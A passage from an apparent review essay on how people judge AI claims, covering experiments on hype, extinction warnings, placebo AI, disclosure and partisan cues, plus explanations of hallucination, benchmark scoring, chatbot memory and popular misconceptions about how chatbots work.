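In *The hype effect*, 622 people in the US each watched one of ten video segments about AI in self-driving cars or finance. The segments ranged from neutral to heavily hyped and described either good or bad outcomes. Hype had little direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists, but viewers who felt more anxious gave lower ratings to scientists, journalists and news sources. Careful listeners would trust a speaker less for exaggerating, but only if they noticed it, and someone who doesn't know how well self-driving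 cars work has little to compare a hyped report with.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Many critics who focus on AI's present failings say that talk of extinction distracts people from those failings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and some in the UK. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. The first group's headlines covered only catastrophic risks, the second's only immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's only benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

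Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people who read them did not consistently worry less about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

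One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many is likely to produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not appear again in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

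People can apparently worry about two things at once, at least during a survey, which answers one version of the critics' complaint. But critics such as Lennard also care about what journalists and politicians spend their time on. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other problems there, even if it doesn't do so in readers' minds.

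Campaigners found the same ranking of concerns when they tested their messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that nearer harms such as lost jobs, strained relationships and damage to mental health raise public concern more. Campaigners who act on this would choose messages for their effect on an audience, so the public may hear less about extinction even if the danger has not changed.

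### Believing in an AI that is not there

Two older experiments show how a description can change what people expect from a system before they use it. Both are based on the placebo effect in medicine, in which patients sometimes feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient because they expect it to work.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues asked people to solve word puzzles. They told some participants that the system would adjust the difficulty to help them, and others that they would get no help. Nobody actually got any. In the first experiment, people who thought the system would respond to their mistakes expected to do better than those told they would get no help. People who thought an AI would watch their faces and heart rates through a webcam showed no clear difference in expectations from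 the no-help group. In a second experiment, 100 participants tried the puzzles both with the supposed webcam AI and without it. They rated their performance as better with the AI, even after they had finished, but they made about the same number of errors either way.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to produce the opposite effect. They gave 64 people a quick letter-recognition test and told them that an AI would adjust the pace. They told about half that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and the rest that it was unreliable and risky and had made users worse and more stressed. Again there was no AI. Both groups expected to do better with it. Their guesses before and after the test averaged 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. When they believed the AI was on, they did respond slightly faster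 and more accurately, but accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

A warning that an AI makes people worse at a task seems to have had surprisingly little effect. But the sample was only 64 people, and those who read the warning were a little less optimistic about their overall performance, so a modest effect may have gone undetected. Only 27 participants fully believed that an AI was present.

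Kloft and colleagues then gave the warning to another 90 people and made about half of them answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The people who had to answer the questions no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, although they still expected to do somewhat better overall. The warning may therefore have failed in the first experiment partly because people had not taken it in. People may also fail to take in the warning that ChatGPT shows under every answer.

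Negative information had a large effect in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment and a small one here, perhaps because people were judging different things. Few people have a settled opinion about AI's electricity use, but many assume that a computer system is there to help them, especially if researchers have invited them to try it. Both placebo experiments are also old for this field. Kosch and colleagues did theirs before ChatGPT existed, and people who have since used chatbots for years may start with different expectations.

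### Why disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire

Making partisan sources declare their interests can help listeners allow for bias, but it may not help enough, and under some conditions it leaves listeners worse off. For example, influencers label sponsored posts, researchers list their funders, and AI companies put their names on their own announcements.

In the classic experiment, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look at the jar gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participants' estimates were accurate, and others earned more when the estimates were high. Only some of the participants whose adviser gained from a high estimate knew about this incentive.

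Advisers with a conflict of interest gave higher suggestions, and gave even higher ones when they knew that the estimators had learned of the conflict. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore left the advisers better off and the estimators worse off.

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave a listener more suspicious but less accurate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a jar holds $16. An adviser whose interest is secret suggests $20, and the listener routinely takes off $3 and estimates $17. If the adviser has to disclose the interest, they suggest $24. The listener now takes off $5, which feels like a lot, and estimates $19. That is $3 too high, compared with $1 too high before.

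Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect listeners to discount what they say, and inflate their advice to compensate. They may also feel that listeners who were warned have only themselves to blame. Listeners, meanwhile, have trouble ignoring a number after hearing it. They use it as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little.

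Listeners also lack the information they need to judge how much to discount a one-sided message. They can learn from a label such as "sponsored" that the speaker has an interest, but not how much that interest has changed the message. The listener in the tax example needed to know how often the seller would praise a bad assistant, and no disclosure rule requires sellers to reveal that.

The experiment applies better to a paid review of an AI tool than to an AI company's own launch, because viewers may not realise that a reviewer has a sponsor, while OpenAI obviously wants to sell ChatGPT. Concern for their reputations could also restrain companies and established reviewers, but would not have restrained the advisers in a short experiment. Disclosure is still useful to listeners who can find another source. The estimators couldn't, since they had only one adviser and their own brief look at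 the jar.

### What group identity adds

People might also reject a message out of loyalty to their own group, because it comes from the other side. This can look like discounting a speaker for bias, since both make the message less persuasive. But people who discount for bias are trying to judge what the message is worth rather than defend their group.

In the most relevant study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic question with ChatGPT. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters say or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

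Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that chatbots can have biases, which AI companies try to correct. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party the participant opposed. One of these two groups also saw material on Altman's possible political ties and a picture of him with Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, chosen to put the participant off.

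Without a warning, people's agreement with their original view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger party warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in ChatGPT's influence. That warning also lowered the share who abandoned their view entirely from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general statement about bias did not have the same effect as the party warnings, so it mattered which way people thought ChatGPT leaned.

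Some of the results suggest that loyalty influenced how people responded. Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, whereas they might have put less effort into the conversation if they had simply dismissed ChatGPT as biased. The effect also persisted when DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether the participant's mistaken view matched their own party's position, which is hard to explain as sensible discounting of a biased source. When a Republican who supports rent control hears a supposedly left-leaning chatbot argue against it, the chatbot is arguing against its supposed leaning, which should make the argument more convincing than it would be from a neutral source.

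Other results count against a strong version of the loyalty explanation. The warning had no clearly greater effect on committed partisans or on people who especially distrusted the other party, even though their party loyalty was strongest. It worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. ChatGPT kept 72% of its influence even with the stronger warning, so people who thought they were talking to the other party's chatbot were still influenced by it.

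ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most economists hold, so participants who discounted its arguments more ended up further from expert opinion. The warning also slightly reduced participants' trust in AI chatbots to provide reliable information, by 0.10 standard deviations. This shows that a message about a chatbot's politics can affect how reliable people think chatbots are.

Americans split by party on some questions about AI but not on others. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* found that Republicans were more opposed to regulating AI than Democrats or independents were in April 2026. Yet most voters in that survey preferred stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead over China as a result. Majorities of both parties also told Pew that they had little or no confidence in AI companies.

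People can also be loyal to a side in the argument about AI itself. None of these experiments tested whether AI enthusiasts resist evidence because a critic presents it, or the reverse, so the size of that effect is unknown. Some partisans do accept findings from people they consider hostile. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that takes the danger of extinction seriously, objects strongly to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" as a sign of bias. It still accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result, reasoning that any bias would have pushed the result the other way. That reasoning is sound, but the result was also easy to accept because it supported the essay's argument.

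## Misconceptions about hallucination and memory

People judge what they hear about AI partly by how they imagine it works. Someone who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a database may assume that one that invented court cases had a rare malfunction, while someone who thinks it strings words together at random will wonder how it gets anything right. Researchers call these informal beliefs folk theories. The folk theories that matter most for judging reliability are about why chatbots make things up and what they remember.

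### Why language models make things up

In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to explain where such errors come from.

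Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which developers train a model to produce text resembling a huge body of existing text. The model learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur constantly, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. After training on thousands of sentences about when people were born, the model learns to end such a sentence with a date, even for a person whose birthday never appeared in the text.

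Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum rate for these errors in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. A large share of one-off facts suggests that many similar facts never appeared at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because every capital appears in the text many times.

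They also connect making statements with judging them. Suppose researchers show a model an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and use the probability it gives each statement to sort them. Then

share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share it sorts wrongly − two corrections

A model that misjudges whether 10% of statements are true should produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. This holds when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities match the training text well overall. The proof assumes that every sentence in the training text is true, so removing falsehoods from the text would not be enough to prevent hallucination.

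Developers use the later stages of training to correct such errors, and they partly succeed. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, attributes the remaining errors largely to grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and would guess right on 4 of the other 40. If it guesses, it scores 64 and gives 36 false answers. If it says "I don't know" to those 40, it gives no false answers but ranks lower, with a score of 60.

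OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than the company's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

Penalties for wrong answers would change the best strategy. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. With a one-point penalty, the model that guesses in the example above would score 28, and the one that abstains when unsure would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can answer more freely when the penalty is low.

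Researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two replies inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers but also the number of right ones, so a company that adopted the safeguard would fall in an ordinary ranking.

Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting hallucination as a grading problem that the industry can fix. Other mathematicians can check the theorems, but the claim that grading is the main reason hallucination persists is harder to test because outsiders can't see how companies choose between versions of a model.

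Another theory suggests that better grading may not be enough. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that was trained on every fact it will need but has limited room to store them. They prove that when false claims vastly outnumber facts, the best use of that space, at least by the standard measure of training error, is to recognise every fact and accept some false claims with equal confidence, rather than to forget some of the facts.

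The cost of avoiding this is easiest to see in a system that accepts every fact it has stored and gives only yes-or-no answers. It needs about

bits of memory per fact = log₂(1 / share of false claims it accepts)

A system that accepts 1% of false claims needs about 6.6 bits of memory per fact, and one that accepts 0.1% needs about 10. At the 1% rate, a system would accept three or four of the 364 wrong birthdays for each person. A developer can make a model stricter, but it will then reject some facts it could have stated correctly. Developers can also reduce hallucination by devoting more of a model's capacity to facts or letting it consult outside sources.

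### What search changes and how often models err now

When a chatbot searches the web, it copies text from the pages it finds into the conversation, and the model can use that text to write its reply. The model then doesn't need to have a fact stored in its weights, which is why Guo and Li expect outside information to help. Lin gives the example of PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers. It was right on 85.2% of the research questions it chose to answer, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

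Search also introduces errors. Shao (2025) reports in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A model can also misreport an accurate page or answer without searching. And search can't find answers that nobody has published, such as most private people's birthdays.

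If a chatbot gives a reference without searching, users need to check that the publication exists. If it searched, the publication probably exists, but users still need to check that it isn't a joke and that it supports the claim.

Some of the most recent figures for models working without search come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The table gives later results. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of right answers and the net score, and subtracting the net score from the share of right answers gives the share of wrong answers.

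| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

In Artificial Analysis's results from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than any other model. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that November, gave about a third as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5. The test questions are deliberately hard, so a user who asks everyday questions with search on should see fewer errors.

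The last column shows what the benchmark calls the hallucination rate. A critic could truthfully report that the leading model has a hallucination rate of 57%, and most listeners would conclude that more than half its answers are false, when the figure is 12%. A low rate can mislead as well. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve that by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

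### What the public thinks a chatbot is doing

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI works, and later released the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of the data, found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. People were much less sure what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question.

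| What people thought the chatbot was doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a person in the background | 6% |

The survey counted only the "guessing" answer as correct. Regular users did no better than others, with 27% choosing it and 44% choosing the database.

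Of the respondents, 51% knew that "hallucination" means that an AI makes things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know the term (52% to 49%), but the gap could easily be chance. These answers don't show whether people expect errors, since a user who has caught several false answers may never have heard the term.

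The scoring of the question about what a chatbot does is open to dispute. Several chatbots could search the web by then, and many people encountered AI through a search engine. In a Pew Research Center survey from the same month, 65% of US adults said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Pollsters also describe AI use as looking things up. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans had used AI to "look up the answer to a question". Someone thinking of an AI that searches the web could reasonably have rejected "guessing".

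"Looking up the exact answer in a database" is wrong even when the model can search, because it still writes new text that may not match its sources. "Guessing" is also a poor description. A model predicts the next word when it names the capital of France, but it is hardly guessing in the everyday sense. Kalai and colleagues use the word only for answers a model gives when it is uncertain. The 21% who chose prewritten responses may have been thinking of older customer-service chatbots, many of which follow scripts.

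The 45% therefore probably includes both people who expect a chatbot to repeat verified facts and people who were roughly describing search. A better question might have asked what a chatbot does when it can't find an answer. *How do people think AI works?* suggests that thinking of a chatbot as a database leads people to trust it too much. This is plausible, but the paper's figures don't compare trust between people who think of chatbots in different ways.

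### How engineering students explain hallucination

Technical education reduces these misconceptions but does not remove them. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at a university in Abu Dhabi three open questions. Fifty-two students answered the question about why language models hallucinate, and Shoufan and Esmaeil found four kinds of explanation in their answers.

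Some students described the model as a kind of search engine that makes something up when its database has no answer. Others said it predicts likely words from patterns, without checking whether the result is true. A third explanation was that it doesn't understand what it is saying, and a smaller group blamed vague or incomplete prompts.

The search-engine picture predicts more errors about obscure facts, which is roughly right, since models do err more on topics the training text barely covers. But it also implies that hallucination would stop if the database were complete. Guo and Li's result counts directly against this, because their imaginary model has been exposed to every fact and still accepts false claims.

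The explanation that models do not understand is harder to judge. Shoufan and Esmaeil treat it as a sophisticated insight, but they go too far when they add that models cannot recognise uncertainty at all. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was right, and most of the models Barkan and colleagues tested predicted their own failures better than chance.

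The students wrote under their own names for a course and could look things up, so their answers may make them seem better informed than they were. One mentioned doing some research first.

### Weights, context and stored memory

People also misunderstand chatbots when they talk about "memory" as one thing, whereas Lin distinguishes three kinds. The model's weights hold a compressed, imperfect version of what it learned in training, and they don't change while people use it. The context is everything the product gives the model for the current reply, including the conversation so far and any pages it has fetched. Stored memory is the saved notes, user profiles, old chats and uploaded files that the company keeps outside the model. It affects a reply only when the product copies some of it into the context.

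The context has a limited length, so a product has to shorten a very long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that its coding tool, Codex, used to summarise earlier work when the context filled up, and that each summary could lose details, such as why a previous fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, the tool can keep notes outside the context and search earlier parts of a session. When a chatbot seems to forget an instruction after several hours, the cause may be a summary that left it out.

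Companies differ in what they save by default, and they change the defaults. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from a list of saved facts to past chats in general. That August, Google started switching on a similar feature in Gemini by default. The same month, Anthropic began asking individual Claude users whether it could train future models on their chats, with the permission already switched on. Memory and training usually have separate controls, so switching off one may leave the other on. A product's current settings are a better guide than what a friend or an article said a year ago.

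### What happens to a correction

Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks a chatbot about the business, and the chatbot says it is open on Mondays. The owner points out that it is closed on Mondays. The chatbot apologises and gives the right hours.

Many people find it natural to correct a chatbot as they would a colleague. In *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the US and India by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), people who were critical of the news media were patient with chatbots and gently asked them to correct mistakes. A correction becomes part of the conversation's context, so later replies in that conversation will probably take it into account, but the model's weights do not change. Shoufan and Esmaeil call the result an "illusion of learning". If the chatbot apologises, that shows little about who was right, because it may also apologise when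 the user is mistaken.

In the owner's next conversation, the chatbot may get the hours right if the product saved a note or can search old chats. Otherwise, it may well repeat the mistake. A saved note can also do harm, because the product will save a user's false correction as readily as a true one, and it may bring up a true one where it isn't relevant.

Nothing has changed for other users. They use the same model weights as the owner, but the product does not give their conversations the owner's context or notes. A customer who asks tomorrow about Monday may still get the original wrong answer. The owner would do better to correct the bakery's website, which a chatbot with search can find.

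A later model might learn from the correction if the owner's settings allow the company to train on the chat and the company does so. Even then, the correction would be a single mention of an arbitrary fact, which is the kind that models learn worst. If the next version gives the right hours, it more likely learned them from the website or looked them up there. The owner could easily mistake the improvement for proof that the chatbot remembered the correction.

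### Four beliefs about chatbot memory

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought chatbot memory worked, using ChatGPT as the main example. They found four beliefs, each of which has some basis but could lead people to misjudge both reliability and privacy.

| Belief about memory | What is right about it | Possible mistake about reliability | Possible mistake about privacy |
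|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts for one conversation | The context does work this way | Expecting a new chat to be free of an old error that the product has saved | Sharing secrets in the belief that they vanish when the chat closes |
| It adds chats to the model's training | Some companies train later models on chats | Expecting a correction to improve answers for everyone | Fearing that other users can see a secret at once, while overlooking saved notes that the user could delete |
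| It picks out and summarises what matters | Some products do save such notes | Assuming that the notes are accurate and complete | Feeling watched, and holding back even harmless information |
| "I don't know how it works" | It is an honest answer | Being unable to tell why an old detail has reappeared | Leaving the settings as the company chose them |

Some of these beliefs affected what people did. Users who thought that memory ended with the conversation started new chats to get rid of a faulty instruction. That works if the instruction was only in the old chat's context. But one participant said that questions about combustion later turned up in answers about unrelated coursework. If the product had stored those questions, starting a new chat would not prevent this.

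People who held the second belief worried most about training. One participant feared that the company was using personal data for training "from the very beginning". That is possible, but it is a different risk from another user reading the chat, and users need a different setting to avoid it. The third belief came closest to how ChatGPT's saved memories work, and people who held it often had some technical background. They still could not see what the product had inferred about them. One said that it showed when it updated its memory but not which memories it had used in a reply.

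Technical knowledge did not always help. An AI researcher in the group had never used the memory feature, and another participant had turned it on but never opened the page for managing it. A third participant doubted that deleting a memory in the app removed it from the company's database. That doubt is reasonable, since a saved memory and the chat it came from can be separate records.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often people with each belief disclosed secrets or trusted wrong answers, so most of the mistakes in the table are inferred from what each belief would make likely. We also cannot tell from the interviews how common each belief is, because there were only 18 participants, most of them students. Some participants listed versions of ChatGPT that are now several generations old, and people who have since used chatbots with more memory may think differently.

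### How slogans become folk theories

People who explain AI in public often compress their case into a slogan, and Lin argues that slogans can become folk theories. Many of these slogans began as careful arguments or comparisons with a limited scope. "Stochastic parrots", for example, was shorthand for a broad critique of very large models, the origins of their training data and the harms of human-sounding text. People who repeat the phrase as a complete account of what language models are keep only the claim that models combine words without reference to meaning, and leave out the rest of the critique.

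Lin's point applies to experts too, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation rather than the person who gives it. Lin's classification lists six misconceptions.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Developers first train models to predict the next word | Further training and tools change what the finished product can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | Training captures common patterns | Different prompts and settings can bring out uncommon ones |
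| It only copies its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Products can save notes, and the weights stay fixed during use | Weights, context and stored memory are separate |
| Its safety training is a filter that anyone could lift off | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
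| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Being good at a task is different from having goals or feelings |

Slogans such as "just autocomplete" make AI sound trivial and encourage people to trust it too little, while slogans such as "emergent minds" make it sound like a person or something greater and encourage people to trust it too much.

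Calling a language model "just autocomplete" leaves out how much its performance can depend on the tools it uses. Lin reports that when researchers connected a language model to US government biology databases, it scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The connected model was still predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that this reveals very little about what they can do.

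### "Hallucination is inevitable"

The belief that nobody can fix hallucination grew out of a theorem that holds only under certain conditions. The main one, stated in the title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is that the model is calibrated. In this statistical sense, which is unrelated to calibrated trust, a model is calibrated if the probability it gives to a group of statements matches how often statements in that group occur in the kind of text it learned from. The first stage of training tends to produce calibrated models, but later training can change that. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model which avoids hallucination should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

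Writers soon left out the condition. Shao cites the theorem as evidence that AI tools produce some false information "regardless of how they are used", and concludes that hallucination will persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. In May 2026, the news site Skila AI told readers that OpenAI had "just proved its own product can't be fixed", citing the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues.

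OpenAI had said nearly the opposite in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of that paper for general readers. It lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. The claim that hallucinations are inevitable is closer to the truth for a model that has to be useful, because Guo and Li show that such a model must refuse more often or use more memory to give fewer false answers.

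People who believe the slogan that "AI always hallucinates" may trust AI too little in two ways. They may not notice that error rates have fallen, because they assume that a fault that can't be eliminated can't be reduced either. They may also expect errors everywhere, when models are far more reliable on capital cities than on the birthdays of private individuals. But the advice that usually accompanies the slogan, to plan for mistakes, is sound. A lawyer who checks every citation because of this belief is right to check, even though the belief is mistaken.

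### "Emergent" abilities

Researchers at Google and elsewhere popularised the word "emergent" in a 2022 paper, using it narrowly for abilities that larger models had and smaller ones did not. Whether such abilities really appear suddenly is disputed, since a test that gives no credit for partly right answers can make steady progress look sudden. In either case, the term compared models of different sizes and implied nothing about a mind.

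In April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody expected them to have. Its example was a Google program that had adapted to Bengali, a language it supposedly had no training in. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, pointed out that Google's documentation for the model listed Bengali in its training text. Learning from a small amount of Bengali is impressive, but the model had not learned the language without any training in it.

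A viewer who accepted the programme's version could reasonably expect a chatbot to pick up whatever a task requires, even with little or no training for it. Like the bakery owner, the viewer might also expect it to learn from being corrected. The slogan is partly true, because developers do not plan each of a model's abilities and are sometimes surprised by them, but that unpredictability is a reason to test a model on a new task before trusting it.

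A company can also use an inflated picture of AI to try to avoid blame. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. In the legal case that followed, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. As Lin notes, the tribunal rejected the idea and held the airline liable.

### Whether slogans change how much people trust AI

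Lin argues that people hear a slogan, adopt it as a theory of how AI works, and then trust or use AI wrongly as a result. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but Lin argues for the connection between them mostly by analysing what people and institutions write.

On the first step, Lin cites research showing that computer scientists increasingly describe AI in human terms and that news coverage amplifies this language. That research shows how the language spreads but not whether readers believe it. On the last step, Lin cites nationally representative studies that link the metaphors people use for AI to their trust in it and their willingness to adopt it. The causation could go either way, since people who already trust a chatbot may be more inclined to compare it to a friend. Other studies Lin cites found that human-like features in a chatbot's interface changed how people judged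 its accuracy and risks. These studies come closer to showing cause, but they concern the product's design rather than what someone said about it.

The institutional examples come from academic publishers. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin reads this as a version of "just autocomplete", because the warning leaves out search, tools and checking. Lin also objects to the American Psychological Association's caution that the organization running an AI tool will probably have access to whatever people enter, on the grounds that products store data in different ways. This caution seems more defensible, because an author who does not know how a particular product works is wise to assume that the company can read a confidential manuscript.

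These policies may have little influence. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had adopted rules on AI, and AI-assisted writing was no less common in those journals than in the others. The rules were mostly requests that authors disclose their use of AI, so the result is weak evidence of what authors believe, but it suggests that people can read an institution's warnings about AI and keep using it as before.

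The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues on AI and the environment showed that a single paragraph can change opinions, at least for a few minutes. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with the slogans "just autocomplete" and "emergent mind". A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of these slogans or a plain description of how a chatbot works, then ask them to choose which of the chatbot's answers to check on tasks where the researchers already know the error rate.

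## What people learn from using AI themselves

Someone who has heard that a chatbot is "just autocomplete", or that it is like a PhD-level expert, can open one and try it. Personal use has a clear advantage over testimony because nobody is trying to persuade the user. But users see only a small sample of a system's answers, and they have to work out for themselves which ones are wrong.

### Judging the next answer by the last one

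Nobody can try a chatbot on everything, so users extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way they do this the human generalization function, and write it as

b(x | x′, f)

After seeing how a model answers one question, a person may change their estimate of how likely it is to answer a different question correctly. For example, someone might lower their estimate for a question about metabolism from 60% to 40% after seeing the model fail a chemistry question.

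Vafa and colleagues measured the function by asking people online how likely a language model was to get a question right, showing them a model's answer to another question, and then asking about the first question again. They never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimates for the other, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs where it would. They collected 18,972 examples.

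Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's estimates. When BERT simulated people's reactions to random pairs, the chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

A more capable model can make more mistakes in practice, because people choose what to ask it based on what they think it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all calculus, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. It gets the single-variable problems wrong, which are a third of the total.

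Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. When overconfidence and underconfidence were equally harmful, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1. When errors were so harmful that a user should be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first, at 0.392.

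That gap is tiny. Because errors are penalized so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, and they would have given all eight models a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The expectations were also BERT's predictions, not answers from people who had used each model. All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but what people ask a system to do still depends on what they think it can do.

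### Expecting AI to struggle where people do

People often assume that tasks they find hard are also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to the version of ChatGPT then available, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT was as likely to solve problems people found hard as problems they found easy. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, although difficulty affected these forecasts only about half as much as their forecasts of a person's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

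Some of these expectations persisted even after a good deal of practice. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants make 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI, and told them each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Always using the AI lowered the expected score, though not by much, from 14.4 right answers to about 13.2 on a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems.

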